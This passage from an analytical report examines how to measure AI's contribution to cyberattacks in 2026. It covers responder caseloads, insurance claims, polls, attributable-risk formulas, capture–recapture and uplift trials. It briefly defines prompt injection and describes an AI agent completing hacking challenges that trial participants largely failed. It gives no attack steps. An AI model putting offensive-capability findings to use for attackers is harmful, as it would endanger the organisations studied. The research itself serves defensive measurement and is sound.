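The median of the seven is 41%. Other firms used different comparisons, so their figures are hard to combine with these. For example, Cisco's incident volume was more than double its average for 2026, but a yearly average understates the normal level for October if cases have been climbing steadily. A firm whose caseload grew by 5% every month from January would be 23% above its ten-month average in October without any special surge. Kroll seems to have had such a climb, since its head of incident response said that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the last (Hinton, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, 2026).

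Hinton adds that Kroll sells incident response and so has a commercial interest in this trend. Most firms in the survey have the same interest. A firm's caseload can also grow because it has won more customers, and few of the figures allow for that. Sophos and Huntress would gain from reporting a surge too, so their flat counts are harder to dismiss as marketing. Rapid7's vice president was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. The firm's count of severe incidents had stayed level, and the increase came from less serious intrusions. This is roughly what you'd expect if AI mainly helped less skilled attackers, but better detection of minor intrusions would produce the same pattern.

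Other data from the months before October also show increases. *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) reports that British organisations notified the country's data protection regulator of 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter. The previous record was set in 2023, well before AI systems could carry out long attacks by themselves, so a high quarter is not by itself a sign that AI was involved. Data from the insurance broker Marsh also show a sharp rise in incidents at businesses, which the headline of Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) describes only as coinciding with advances in AI.

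Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from a security firm owned by an insurer, shows a 38% rise in reported ransomware incidents from the second quarter to the third. Where investigators could tell how the attack began, the share that started with a security hole in an internet-facing service doubled from 14% to 28%. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. If those shares hold for all incidents, the number that began this way rose from 14 to 39, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. AI that finds and exploits holes quickly could have caused this, but so could a few serious flaws in popular products.

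The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of attacks. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun using their models to find flaws so that software makers could fix them, so this number can rise because defenders are finding more flaws. A list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited is more informative. In *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, Stevenson (2026) calculated that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had added 246 entries to its list by the end of September, one more than in the whole of 2025. That is about a third above the previous year's pace, although one entry can represent a single attack or thousands.

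### When responders run out of staff

A firm's caseload stops growing once its staff can't take on more cases, even if more victims call. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Martin reports that some British firms have also turned clients away. The number of victims could therefore have risen more in October than caseloads did.

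Requests for help can overstate a rise in breaches, because a victim turned away by one firm will call others. Suppose 100 companies suffer a breach in a normal month, each calls one firm, and the firms can take 100 cases between them. If breaches rise to 150, and the 50 companies turned away each call three more firms, requests triple from 100 to 300 while breaches rise by only half.

| | Normal month | Busy month | Change |
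|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a breach | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Cases the firms take on | 100 | 100 | none |
| Calls the firms receive | 100 | 300 | +200% |

The Reuters survey found no surge in cases, but calls to security companies rose sharply. GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls from regular customers, and the cloud security company Wiz received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. An analyst who counted those requests would think that breaches had tripled, but some may have been false alarms, which become more common when hacking is in the news.

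Incidents can also take more work even when their number stays the same. Claims Journal reports that Sophos billed 23% more hours in October than a year earlier for the same number of incidents. The attacks may have been more complicated, or the firm may have chosen harder cases when it couldn't take them all.

### Records that stayed flat or fell

The non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 data breaches in the United States in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year before. Stevenson also gives the Clearinghouse's total of 343 million exposed records, but nearly 80% of that comes from a breach of the education platform Canvas, whose attackers claimed to have taken the data of 275 million people. Public filings confirm about 18,400. The number of breaches is therefore a better guide than the number of records.

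Insurance claims have an advantage over most other counts because the insurer knows how many customers could have made one. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers medium-sized and large companies with an average yearly revenue of about $2 billion. The last two columns of this table are calculated by multiplying the insurer's figures. Social engineering means tricking people, for example with a fake email or phone call.

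| First half of | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss | Losses per 100 policies | Of which social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | $2.6m | $0.5m |
| 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | $1.9m | $0.9m |
| 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | $0.7m | $0.6m |

Claims rose by 36% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but losses per policy fell by more than 60%. More than two fifths of the extra claims were about wrongful data collection, mostly lawsuits over website tracking software, which don't involve hacking. The fall in losses may shrink as the insurer settles recent claims.

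Resilience believes that AI's clearest effect so far has been to make social engineering more convincing, noting that social engineering's share of losses rose from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years. But much of that rise came from a steep drop in other losses. In dollars per policy, social engineering losses in 2026 were about a third higher than in 2024 and about a third lower than in 2025, which is weak evidence of an effect in either direction.

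Resilience also had no losses from "AI-specific" attacks in the first half of 2026. The insurer uses this term for methods such as prompt injection (feeding hidden instructions to a victim's AI system) and the misuse of AI agents. It doesn't count an ordinary phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot. In one of its cases, a finance chief joined an audio meeting where AI-generated voices imitated the company's chief executive and a lawyer, then wired money at their request. The insurer recovered the full amount, so this attack may not appear in the loss figures even though it used AI.

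### How much could the polls have missed?

In June and September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one.

How large a rise this rules out depends on how many people the polls reached. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), an October survey on a different subject with the same pollster, reached 2,015 adults. If the two cyber polls had 2,000 respondents each, the smallest rise they could reliably detect would depend on how common incidents were initially. The table counts a rise as reliably detectable if the polls would have an 80% chance of finding it at the 95% confidence level, the usual statistical standard.

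| Share of adults with an incident in June | Share needed in September | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 42% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 23.7% | 18% |

These figures assume simple random samples. Epoch AI weighted the answers in the October survey to match the American population, which makes estimates slightly less precise. Polls with similar weighting would therefore need somewhat larger rises.

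The polls could probably have detected a doubling of incidents among adults, but they might easily have missed an increase of a fifth. If 10% of adults had an incident in June, the polls would have had only about an even chance of detecting a rise to 12%. They could have missed even a 50% rise in rarer and more serious incidents, such as the theft of someone's savings.

Edelman also compares September with the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the baseline, the June poll, was taken when earlier AI models were already in use. The flat result therefore does not measure the incidents those models were already causing.

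### How the results can all be true

Laying out the main indicators by victim and period removes most of the apparent conflict.

| What was counted | Population | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks that used AI | Any victim, worldwide | January to mid-November 2026 | 177, up from 80 in all of 2025 |
| Attacks by groups that use AI | Victims that CrowdStrike tracks | 2025 | +89% on 2024 |
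| Responders' cases | Mostly businesses, several countries | October 2026 | Many firms up 30% to 100% |
| Reports to the data regulator | British organisations | July to September 2026 | Highest quarter on record |
| Data breaches | Organisations in the United States | January to June 2026 | About 10% fewer than in 2025 |
| Insurance losses per policy | Medium-sized and large companies | January to June 2026 | More than 60% lower than in 2025 |
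| Adults with a cyber incident | American adults | June and September 2026 | No detectable rise |

All the lower and flat results in the table are from before October. Insurance losses and American breaches could have fallen in the first half of the year and risen in the autumn. The second poll ended before the worst month began. The regulator's record and Beazley Security's figures suggest that the increase had started by the third quarter, at least for organisations.

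The polls are also better evidence about attacks on consumers than about attacks on companies. A ransomware gang can stop a factory for a week without giving any employee a reason to tell a pollster about a cyber incident. Attacks on companies could therefore double without changing the number of adults who notice an attack on themselves.

Finally, only the first two rows depend on somebody recognising that AI was used. Better recognition could have raised those counts, but it can't explain why Sygnia's cases tripled, because the firm counts break-ins whether or not AI was involved. Together, the figures make a real rise in attacks on organisations in the autumn of 2026 likely, but they are much weaker evidence about its size or cause.

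### What share of attacks involves AI?

Estimates of how often attackers use AI differ even more than the counts. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) presents a Ponemon Institute survey of 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. A quarter of the malicious breaches involved AI, mostly deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. IBM describes this as a 56% increase, which implies a share of about 16% the year before.

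Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach, so the share of malicious breaches that involved AI can't show whether breaches became more common. Suppose there were 100 malicious breaches in the first year, 16 of them with AI. The share would reach 25% if breaches with AI rose to 28 and the rest stayed at 84, but also if breaches with AI stayed at 16 and the rest fell to 48. The survey also ended before Mythos Preview came out, so it covers an earlier generation of models than the one blamed for what happened in October.

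CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a figure more than three times IBM's. "Linked to" could include anything from translating a ransom note with a chatbot to having an AI agent run the whole attack. Only 0.4% of the ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 carried its AI label, which depends on victims recognising AI. Security firms can examine the malware, but may class a case as AI-related on slight evidence. IBM and CrowdStrike both sell security products, and reporting a high share of attacks with AI helps them sell newer ones.

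IBM also found that breaches in which attackers used AI cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. AI didn't necessarily cause the difference. These attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, and a breach at a financial firm cost $6.3 million on average, so attackers may have used AI mostly against rich companies, where breaches would be expensive anyway.

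### From "AI was used" to "AI caused it"

Even a perfect count of attacks that used AI would not be an estimate of marginal risk. A criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a phishing email might have tricked the same victim with the misspelled version. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease a risk factor causes, and their formula works here too:

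share of incidents attributable to AI = p × (RR − 1) / RR

Here p is the share of incidents that involved AI. RR, the causal risk ratio, is the number of successful attacks by attackers who used AI, divided by the number they would have carried out without it. If AI let them make 1.5 times as many attempts and made each attempt 1.6 times as likely to succeed, RR would be 2.4.

To see why the formula works, suppose 250 of 1,000 incidents involved AI, so p is 25%. If RR is 1.2, the same attackers would have managed about 208 incidents without AI (250 / 1.2). AI therefore caused 42 of the 1,000 incidents, or about 4%. Multiplying this share by the total number of incidents gives the number that would not have happened without AI.

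| RR | Share attributable to AI if p = 25% | If p = 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI makes no difference) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 13% | 42% |
| 3 | 17% | 56% |
| No limit (impossible without AI) | 25% | 84% |

The share of attacks attributable to AI cannot exceed p, the share that involved AI, and it is much smaller when the relative risk (RR) is low. Even if AI played a part in 84% of attacks, it may have caused only 14% of them, or none.

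None of the 2026 sources measured RR, and comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't would give a misleading estimate. If gangs with AI averaged 12 successful attacks a year and gangs without it averaged four, the ratio would be 3, and AI would appear responsible for 17% of incidents when p is 25%. But if the gangs that adopted AI were already the most capable and would have carried out ten attacks each without it, the true RR would be 1.2 and the share would be 4%.

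The formula also assumes that people have correctly identified which incidents involved AI, and that AI has no effect on the others. Both assumptions are doubtful. If an AI system finds a security hole and criminals then exploit it with ordinary tools, victims and investigators may record the attack as not involving AI, which would make p too low. The formula also leaves out attacks that defenders prevented with AI, and it overstates AI's effect if gangs with AI attack victims whom other gangs would soon have attacked anyway.

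To estimate the share of losses attributable to AI, rather than the share of incidents, p has to be the share of losses from breaches that involve AI. If a quarter of breaches involve AI and cost $6 million each, while the average breach costs $4.99 million, they account for about 30% of losses. The attributable share would then be 5% with an RR of 1.2 and 20% with an RR of 3, provided that AI didn't also raise the cost of each breach.

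Although nobody knows RR, we can still use the formula to test claims about the October surge. Suppose a responder's cases rose from 100 to 150. If AI caused the whole increase, it caused at least 50 of the 150 cases, so at least a third of them involved AI. IBM's 25% would be too low even if none of those attacks could have happened without AI, though the share may well have risen since IBM's survey ended in February. If 84% of the cases involved AI, it could have caused the whole increase only if RR was at least 1.7.

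## Which methods can correct or replace a historical baseline?

No incident catalogue directly shows how much harm would occur without AI. Some methods correct a catalogue for missing or outdated cases, while others replace the historical data with a present-day comparison.

| Method | Error it addresses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | Incidents missing from every list | Appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on another |
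| Late-report correction | Recent incidents that victims haven't reported yet | Reports arrive as quickly as they used to |
| Comparing exposed and less exposed targets | Changes that AI didn't cause | Both groups would have changed alike without AI |
| Controlled trial | Old data and missing failures | The test resembles a real attack |
| Expert elicitation | No usable data | Experts know something that the records don't contain |

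### Estimating unseen incidents from overlapping lists

The simplest way to correct an incomplete list of incidents is to merge it with another list. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) found 2,298 incidents in American state filings that were missing from a national breach database. But merging two lists gives only a minimum count, because some incidents appear on neither.

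Capture–recapture estimates the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones, from the overlap between two catalogues. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by marking and releasing one sample, then checking how many marked animals turn up in a second.

Suppose the police have records of 200 ransomware attacks, a security firm has records of 150, and 30 attacks are on both lists. The police know about 30 of the firm's 150 cases, or 20%. If they know about 20% of all attacks, their 200 cases imply a total of 1,000. In general:

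estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both lists

The two lists contain 320 different attacks, so the estimate implies that another 680 are on neither. The estimate depends on matching the cases correctly. If an analyst missed ten of the 30 matches because the lists spelled victims' names differently, it would rise to 1,500.

The estimate also assumes that the lists are independent, which is rarely true. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives the example of hepatitis patients, who are more likely to go to hospital after a positive blood test. Hospital and laboratory lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, and the formula gives too low a total. The same would happen if the police advised ransomware victims to call a security firm.

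Severity can have this effect even if organisations don't refer victims to each other. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, checked whether fatal incidents in leaked military logs from Iraq also appeared in a tally based largely on press reports. They found likely matches for 94.1% of events that killed at least 20 people, but only 17.4% of those that killed one.

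Cyber incidents could follow a similar pattern, since large companies are more likely than small ones both to call the police and to hire investigators. Suppose there are 100 large incidents and 900 small ones, and each list independently records 80% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones.

| Incidents | True number | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
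| Small | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All, without separating sizes | 1,000 | 170 | 170 | 73 | 396 |

An analyst who ignores incident size misses three fifths of the incidents, because large incidents account for most of the overlap. Estimating each size separately corrects this here only because size is the sole cause of the dependence and the analyst knows it.

When the cause is unknown, an analyst can still test how much it could change the estimated total. In the police example, if being on one list triples the odds of being on the other, the true total is 2,360 instead of 1,000. If it halves the odds, the total is 660. The analyst can't tell which is right from the two lists alone. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models can fit the same data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. It recommends making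 no estimate if no assumption about the missing cases is defensible.

HRDAG (2015), a group that estimates how many killings are missing from human rights records, uses at least three lists so that it can measure the dependence between them. An analyst still has to assume something about the cases on none of the lists, and the estimate excludes incidents that no list could ever record, such as undetected spying.

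### Three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks

In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to companies in the Netherlands. They combined police reports from 2019 to 2022 with a leading incident response firm's cases and the names that ransomware gangs had published on "leak sites" to punish victims who didn't pay. After removing duplicates, they had 477 attacks.

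They estimated 138 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees and 219 on those with 51 to 250. They say about 41% and 40% of these were reported to the police, but those percentages match the shares found on any of the three lists (57 of 138 and 88 of 219). The police lists alone contained 48 and 75 attacks, or about 35% and 34%.

Meurs and colleagues estimated 2,373 attacks on companies with up to 50 employees but judged the figure inflated and unreliable. Their published counts show that it is unstable. The table compares it with estimates from the two-list formula, applied to each pair of lists, and from a three-list model that allows every pair to be dependent.

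| Lists used for small companies | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|
| Response firm and leak sites | 76 |
| Police and response firm | 774 |
| Police and leak sites | 1,162 |
| All three, as published | 2,373 |
| All three, with every pair allowed to be dependent | about 33,000 |

The lowest estimate is impossible because it is below the 332 attacks on small companies already in the lists. It is probably so low because response firms and leak sites both favour larger or more prominent victims. The highest estimate depends heavily on a single attack that appeared in police records and on a leak site but not in the response firm's data. With two such attacks, the estimate would have been about half as large.

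Capture–recapture works best when the lists overlap a lot, which is also when they miss the fewest cases. To use it for AI misuse, researchers would have to match victims across lists, but AI providers' logs often describe attackers instead.

### Correcting for late reports

A catalogue's latest figures are usually too low, because some victims take months to discover an incident or report it. Analysts can correct for the delay if they know how quickly reports arrived in the past.

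Suppose that half of all reports arrive by the end of the quarter in which the incident happened, 80% by the end of the next quarter, and the rest by the end of the one after that. At the end of September, the catalogue might look like this:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded so far | 100 | 96 | 72 |
| Share of reports expected by now | 100% | 80% | 50% |
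| Corrected number | 100 | 120 | 144 |

The recorded counts fall by 28% over the period, while the corrected counts rise by 44%. An analyst who used the recorded counts to judge a model released in April could conclude that attacks had fallen since then.

The correction fails if the delays change. If a new reporting deadline raised the share of reports arriving in the first quarter from 50% to 60%, the July–September figure would be 120, with no growth since the spring. AI could change the delays too, by helping intruders hide longer or helping defenders notice them sooner. The method also can't recover incidents that victims never report.

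### Comparing targets before and after a model release

Even if the counts are complete, attacks may rise after a model comes out for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst can try to account for these other causes by checking whether attacks rose more on targets that the model makes easier to attack than on targets it hardly affects.

Suppose a new model is especially good at breaking into one kind of server. Attacks on companies that use these servers rise from 200 to 300 a year, while attacks on other companies rise from 100 to 120. If attacks on both groups would have grown by 20% without the model, the first group would have had 240, so AI added 60. But if attacks on each group would have grown by 20 a year, AI added 80. Earlier years can show whether attacks on the two groups used to rise and fall together, but not whether they would have continued to.

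Grosz and Raval's study of the FTC's complaint form suited this method unusually well, because complaints by phone provided an unaffected comparison group.

A public AI model, by contrast, becomes available to attackers almost everywhere at once, and a model that helps them attack one kind of target usually helps with others. Suppose half of the 20% growth in attacks on the less exposed companies also came from AI. Without AI, the two groups would have had 220 and 110 attacks, so AI added 90. The comparison would still give 60, because it treats all the growth in the less exposed group as normal.

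A staggered release would help only a little. If a developer launched a model in one country first, analysts could compare that country with its neighbours. But incident records usually show where the victim is, while access restrictions depend on where the attacker is, and criminals often attack victims abroad.

Attackers who switch targets cause a different error. If 20 attacks moved from the less exposed companies to the more exposed ones, the total wouldn't change, but the difference between the groups would grow by 40.

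Defenders get new models too. If the most exposed companies used one to fix their security holes, attacks on them might not rise, and the comparison would measure only the combined effect of attackers and defenders having the model.

### Trials as a baseline measured today

A controlled trial avoids these problems by creating its own comparison group, which uplift studies typically do by assigning participants at random (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026). Because the researchers observe every attempt, including failures, reporting rates cannot distort the difference between the groups. Base-rate drift cannot distort it either, because both groups face the same task at the same time.

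Random assignment prevents skilled people from disproportionately choosing the AI group. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so differences in skill may explain some of the difference in results.

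*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of hacking that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants had AI tools, and the rest did not. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and they attempted three attacks, each a chain of tasks.

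On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who solved a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The increases in completion rate were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

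AI may still have had an effect that the trial failed to detect. Suppose half the participants were novices, split evenly between the groups, and 10% of the novices without AI succeeded. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting the effect if AI raised that rate to about 36%. It would probably not have detected a rise to 20%, even though that would have doubled the novices' success rate.

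The AI also refused requests from half of the participants with access to it, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, and an attacker using a model without them might have gained more.

### Why RAND's conclusion changed

RAND published the trial in May 2026. In June, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. It used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people had to step in only when a program got stuck. Participants in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

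Better models are part of the explanation. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. The study found that the length of the tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it would have roughly doubled between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial came out, and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

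A doubling seems too small to explain the whole change. The models were also used differently. The trial tested how much a chatbot helped people, who had to understand its advice, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong. In the re-test, an agent did these things with almost no human help. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, its results don't show how much each change contributed.

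The re-test wasn't another randomised trial, and one model's run was easier because another model had already made progress on the same target. Still, the earlier participants provide a rough comparison, and the gap between almost no completions and 100% completion is too large for one such advantage to explain.

A trial's baseline is current only when researchers measure it. The negative result was already out of date when RAND published it, since the re-test reflects the AI of April 2026. Re-testing the same tasks with each new model is much faster than recruiting another 157 people, but the old control group will also become outdated as ordinary work involves more AI. Researchers will eventually have to choose between a control group with no AI and one with last year's models, which is the same choice as between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline.

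### What trials leave out

Like AISI's network exercises, a trial can't measure how many people would choose to attack a real company, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to do. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. They suggest that AI gave novices basic skills and motivation to continue, so it might lead more people to attempt an attack.

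Trials also assign a fixed target, whereas real attackers can choose their targets and try many of them. An attacker with a 1% chance of breaking into any given company would have about a 63% chance of at least one success after trying 100 unrelated companies. A trial with one difficult target would make this attacker look almost harmless. If AI reduced the work needed for each attempt, attackers could try more targets, and harm could rise a lot even if the success rate per target stayed the same.

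Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need people who can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides in 23 hacking exercises. Defending agents fixed security holes in 54.3% of cases, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate, so whether defenders appear to be ahead depends on what counts as a successful defence.

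### When do experts add information?

Analysts often ask experts for numbers that neither records nor trials can provide, such as how many new criminals AI would attract. Murray and colleagues estimate uplift this way. Asking experts adds knowledge when they have seen things that aren't in the incident catalogues. An incident responder may have worked on hundreds of cases that never became public, and a police investigator may know why a gang gave up on certain targets. Experts can also recognise that a new security control has made an old base rate useless before the change appears in the yearly figures.

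Adding more experts helps much less if they have all read the same reports. The typical error of an average of several estimates depends on how closely the experts' errors are related:

error of the average = error of one expert × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each expert's estimate of the yearly number of attacks is typically off by 100. If nine experts' errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 33. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is typically off by about 75, and using 100 experts would reduce that only to about 71.

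Agreement among experts can create false confidence in a wrong estimate. If a security vendor published a count that treated every blocked email as an attack, experts who relied on it would all give estimates that were far too high, and their close agreement would look like strong evidence.

To guard against this, an analyst can ask the experts where each number comes from and treat those who cite the same report as a single source. It also helps to ask for estimates before showing anyone a baseline, and to test the experts on questions with known answers. But experts who accurately estimate last year's ransomware payments don't necessarily have good judgement about attacks that have never happened, and even experts with no sources in common may be guessing about those.

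### Reporting duties and the delayed American rule

Better records would make many of these corrections smaller. The most important pending change in the United States is the rule to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organisations would have to report a qualifying incident to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

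The CIRCIA reporting rule isn't in force yet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. As of 10 November, the rule was still pending, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

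The completeness of the new records will depend on whom the rule covers. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) thought, in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, that meetings CISA held in June might indicate how it would resolve the main disputes. But *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published in October, noted that the final rule's text was not public and that it was unclear how much CISA had changed. Many commenters on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope, which would leave more incidents out of the records.

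In the meantime, CISA has improved its reporting form, which since November 2026 has included questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form also describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework. If enough organisations fill it in, analysts could see which stages of an attack become more common after a model release. But CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, so researchers outside government may never see the details.

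The new reporting duty will probably make the number of reports jump when it takes effect, but analysts could still use the new records immediately to check older ones. If covered companies reported 400 ransomware attacks to CISA, and 100 of these also appeared in the FBI's complaints, the FBI's reporting rate for such companies would be about 25%. Mandatory collision reports made a similar check possible for self-driving cars. The estimate requires nearly all covered companies to obey the law, and it might not apply to smaller firms that the law doesn't cover.

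### Presenting a range instead of one number

Until better records exist, an analyst can show how the baseline changes under different plausible assumptions. Suppose a catalogue recorded 10,000 frauds two years ago. The reporting rate was probably between 5% and 20%, and the true number of frauds has since changed by somewhere between −20% and +20% a year. The current baseline is then:

baseline = recorded incidents / reporting rate × (1 + yearly change)²

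| Reporting rate | Falling 20% a year | No change | Rising 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32,000 | 50,000 | 72,000 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 100,000 | 144,000 |
| 5% | 128,000 | 200,000 | 288,000 |

If AI raised the number of frauds by 20% and each cost $10,000, it would add between $64 million and $576 million in losses a year. This range is wide but can still settle some decisions, because the added harm is above a limit of $50 million and below a limit of $1 billion in all nine cases. It is above a limit of $250 million in four of the nine, so a decision based on that limit depends on better data. The baseline varies by a factor of four with the reporting rate and by a factor of 2.25 with the yearly trend, so a survey of victims would probably be more useful than a longer series of complaints.

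The corners of the table, where both rates are at the ends of their ranges, are less likely than the middle if the two rates are unrelated. Murray and colleagues account for this with a simulation that draws from all the ranges together. The result depends on how accurate the ranges are. An analyst who set the reporting rate at 9% to 11% because one survey found 10% would get a precise answer based on little evidence.

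The assumptions also have to fit the records. If complaints rose by 20% in a year, the true number of frauds can't have risen by 20% while the reporting rate also rose from 10% to 12%, because complaints would then have risen by 44%. A simulation that varies the trend and the reporting rate separately in every year will include impossible combinations like this one unless the analyst removes them.
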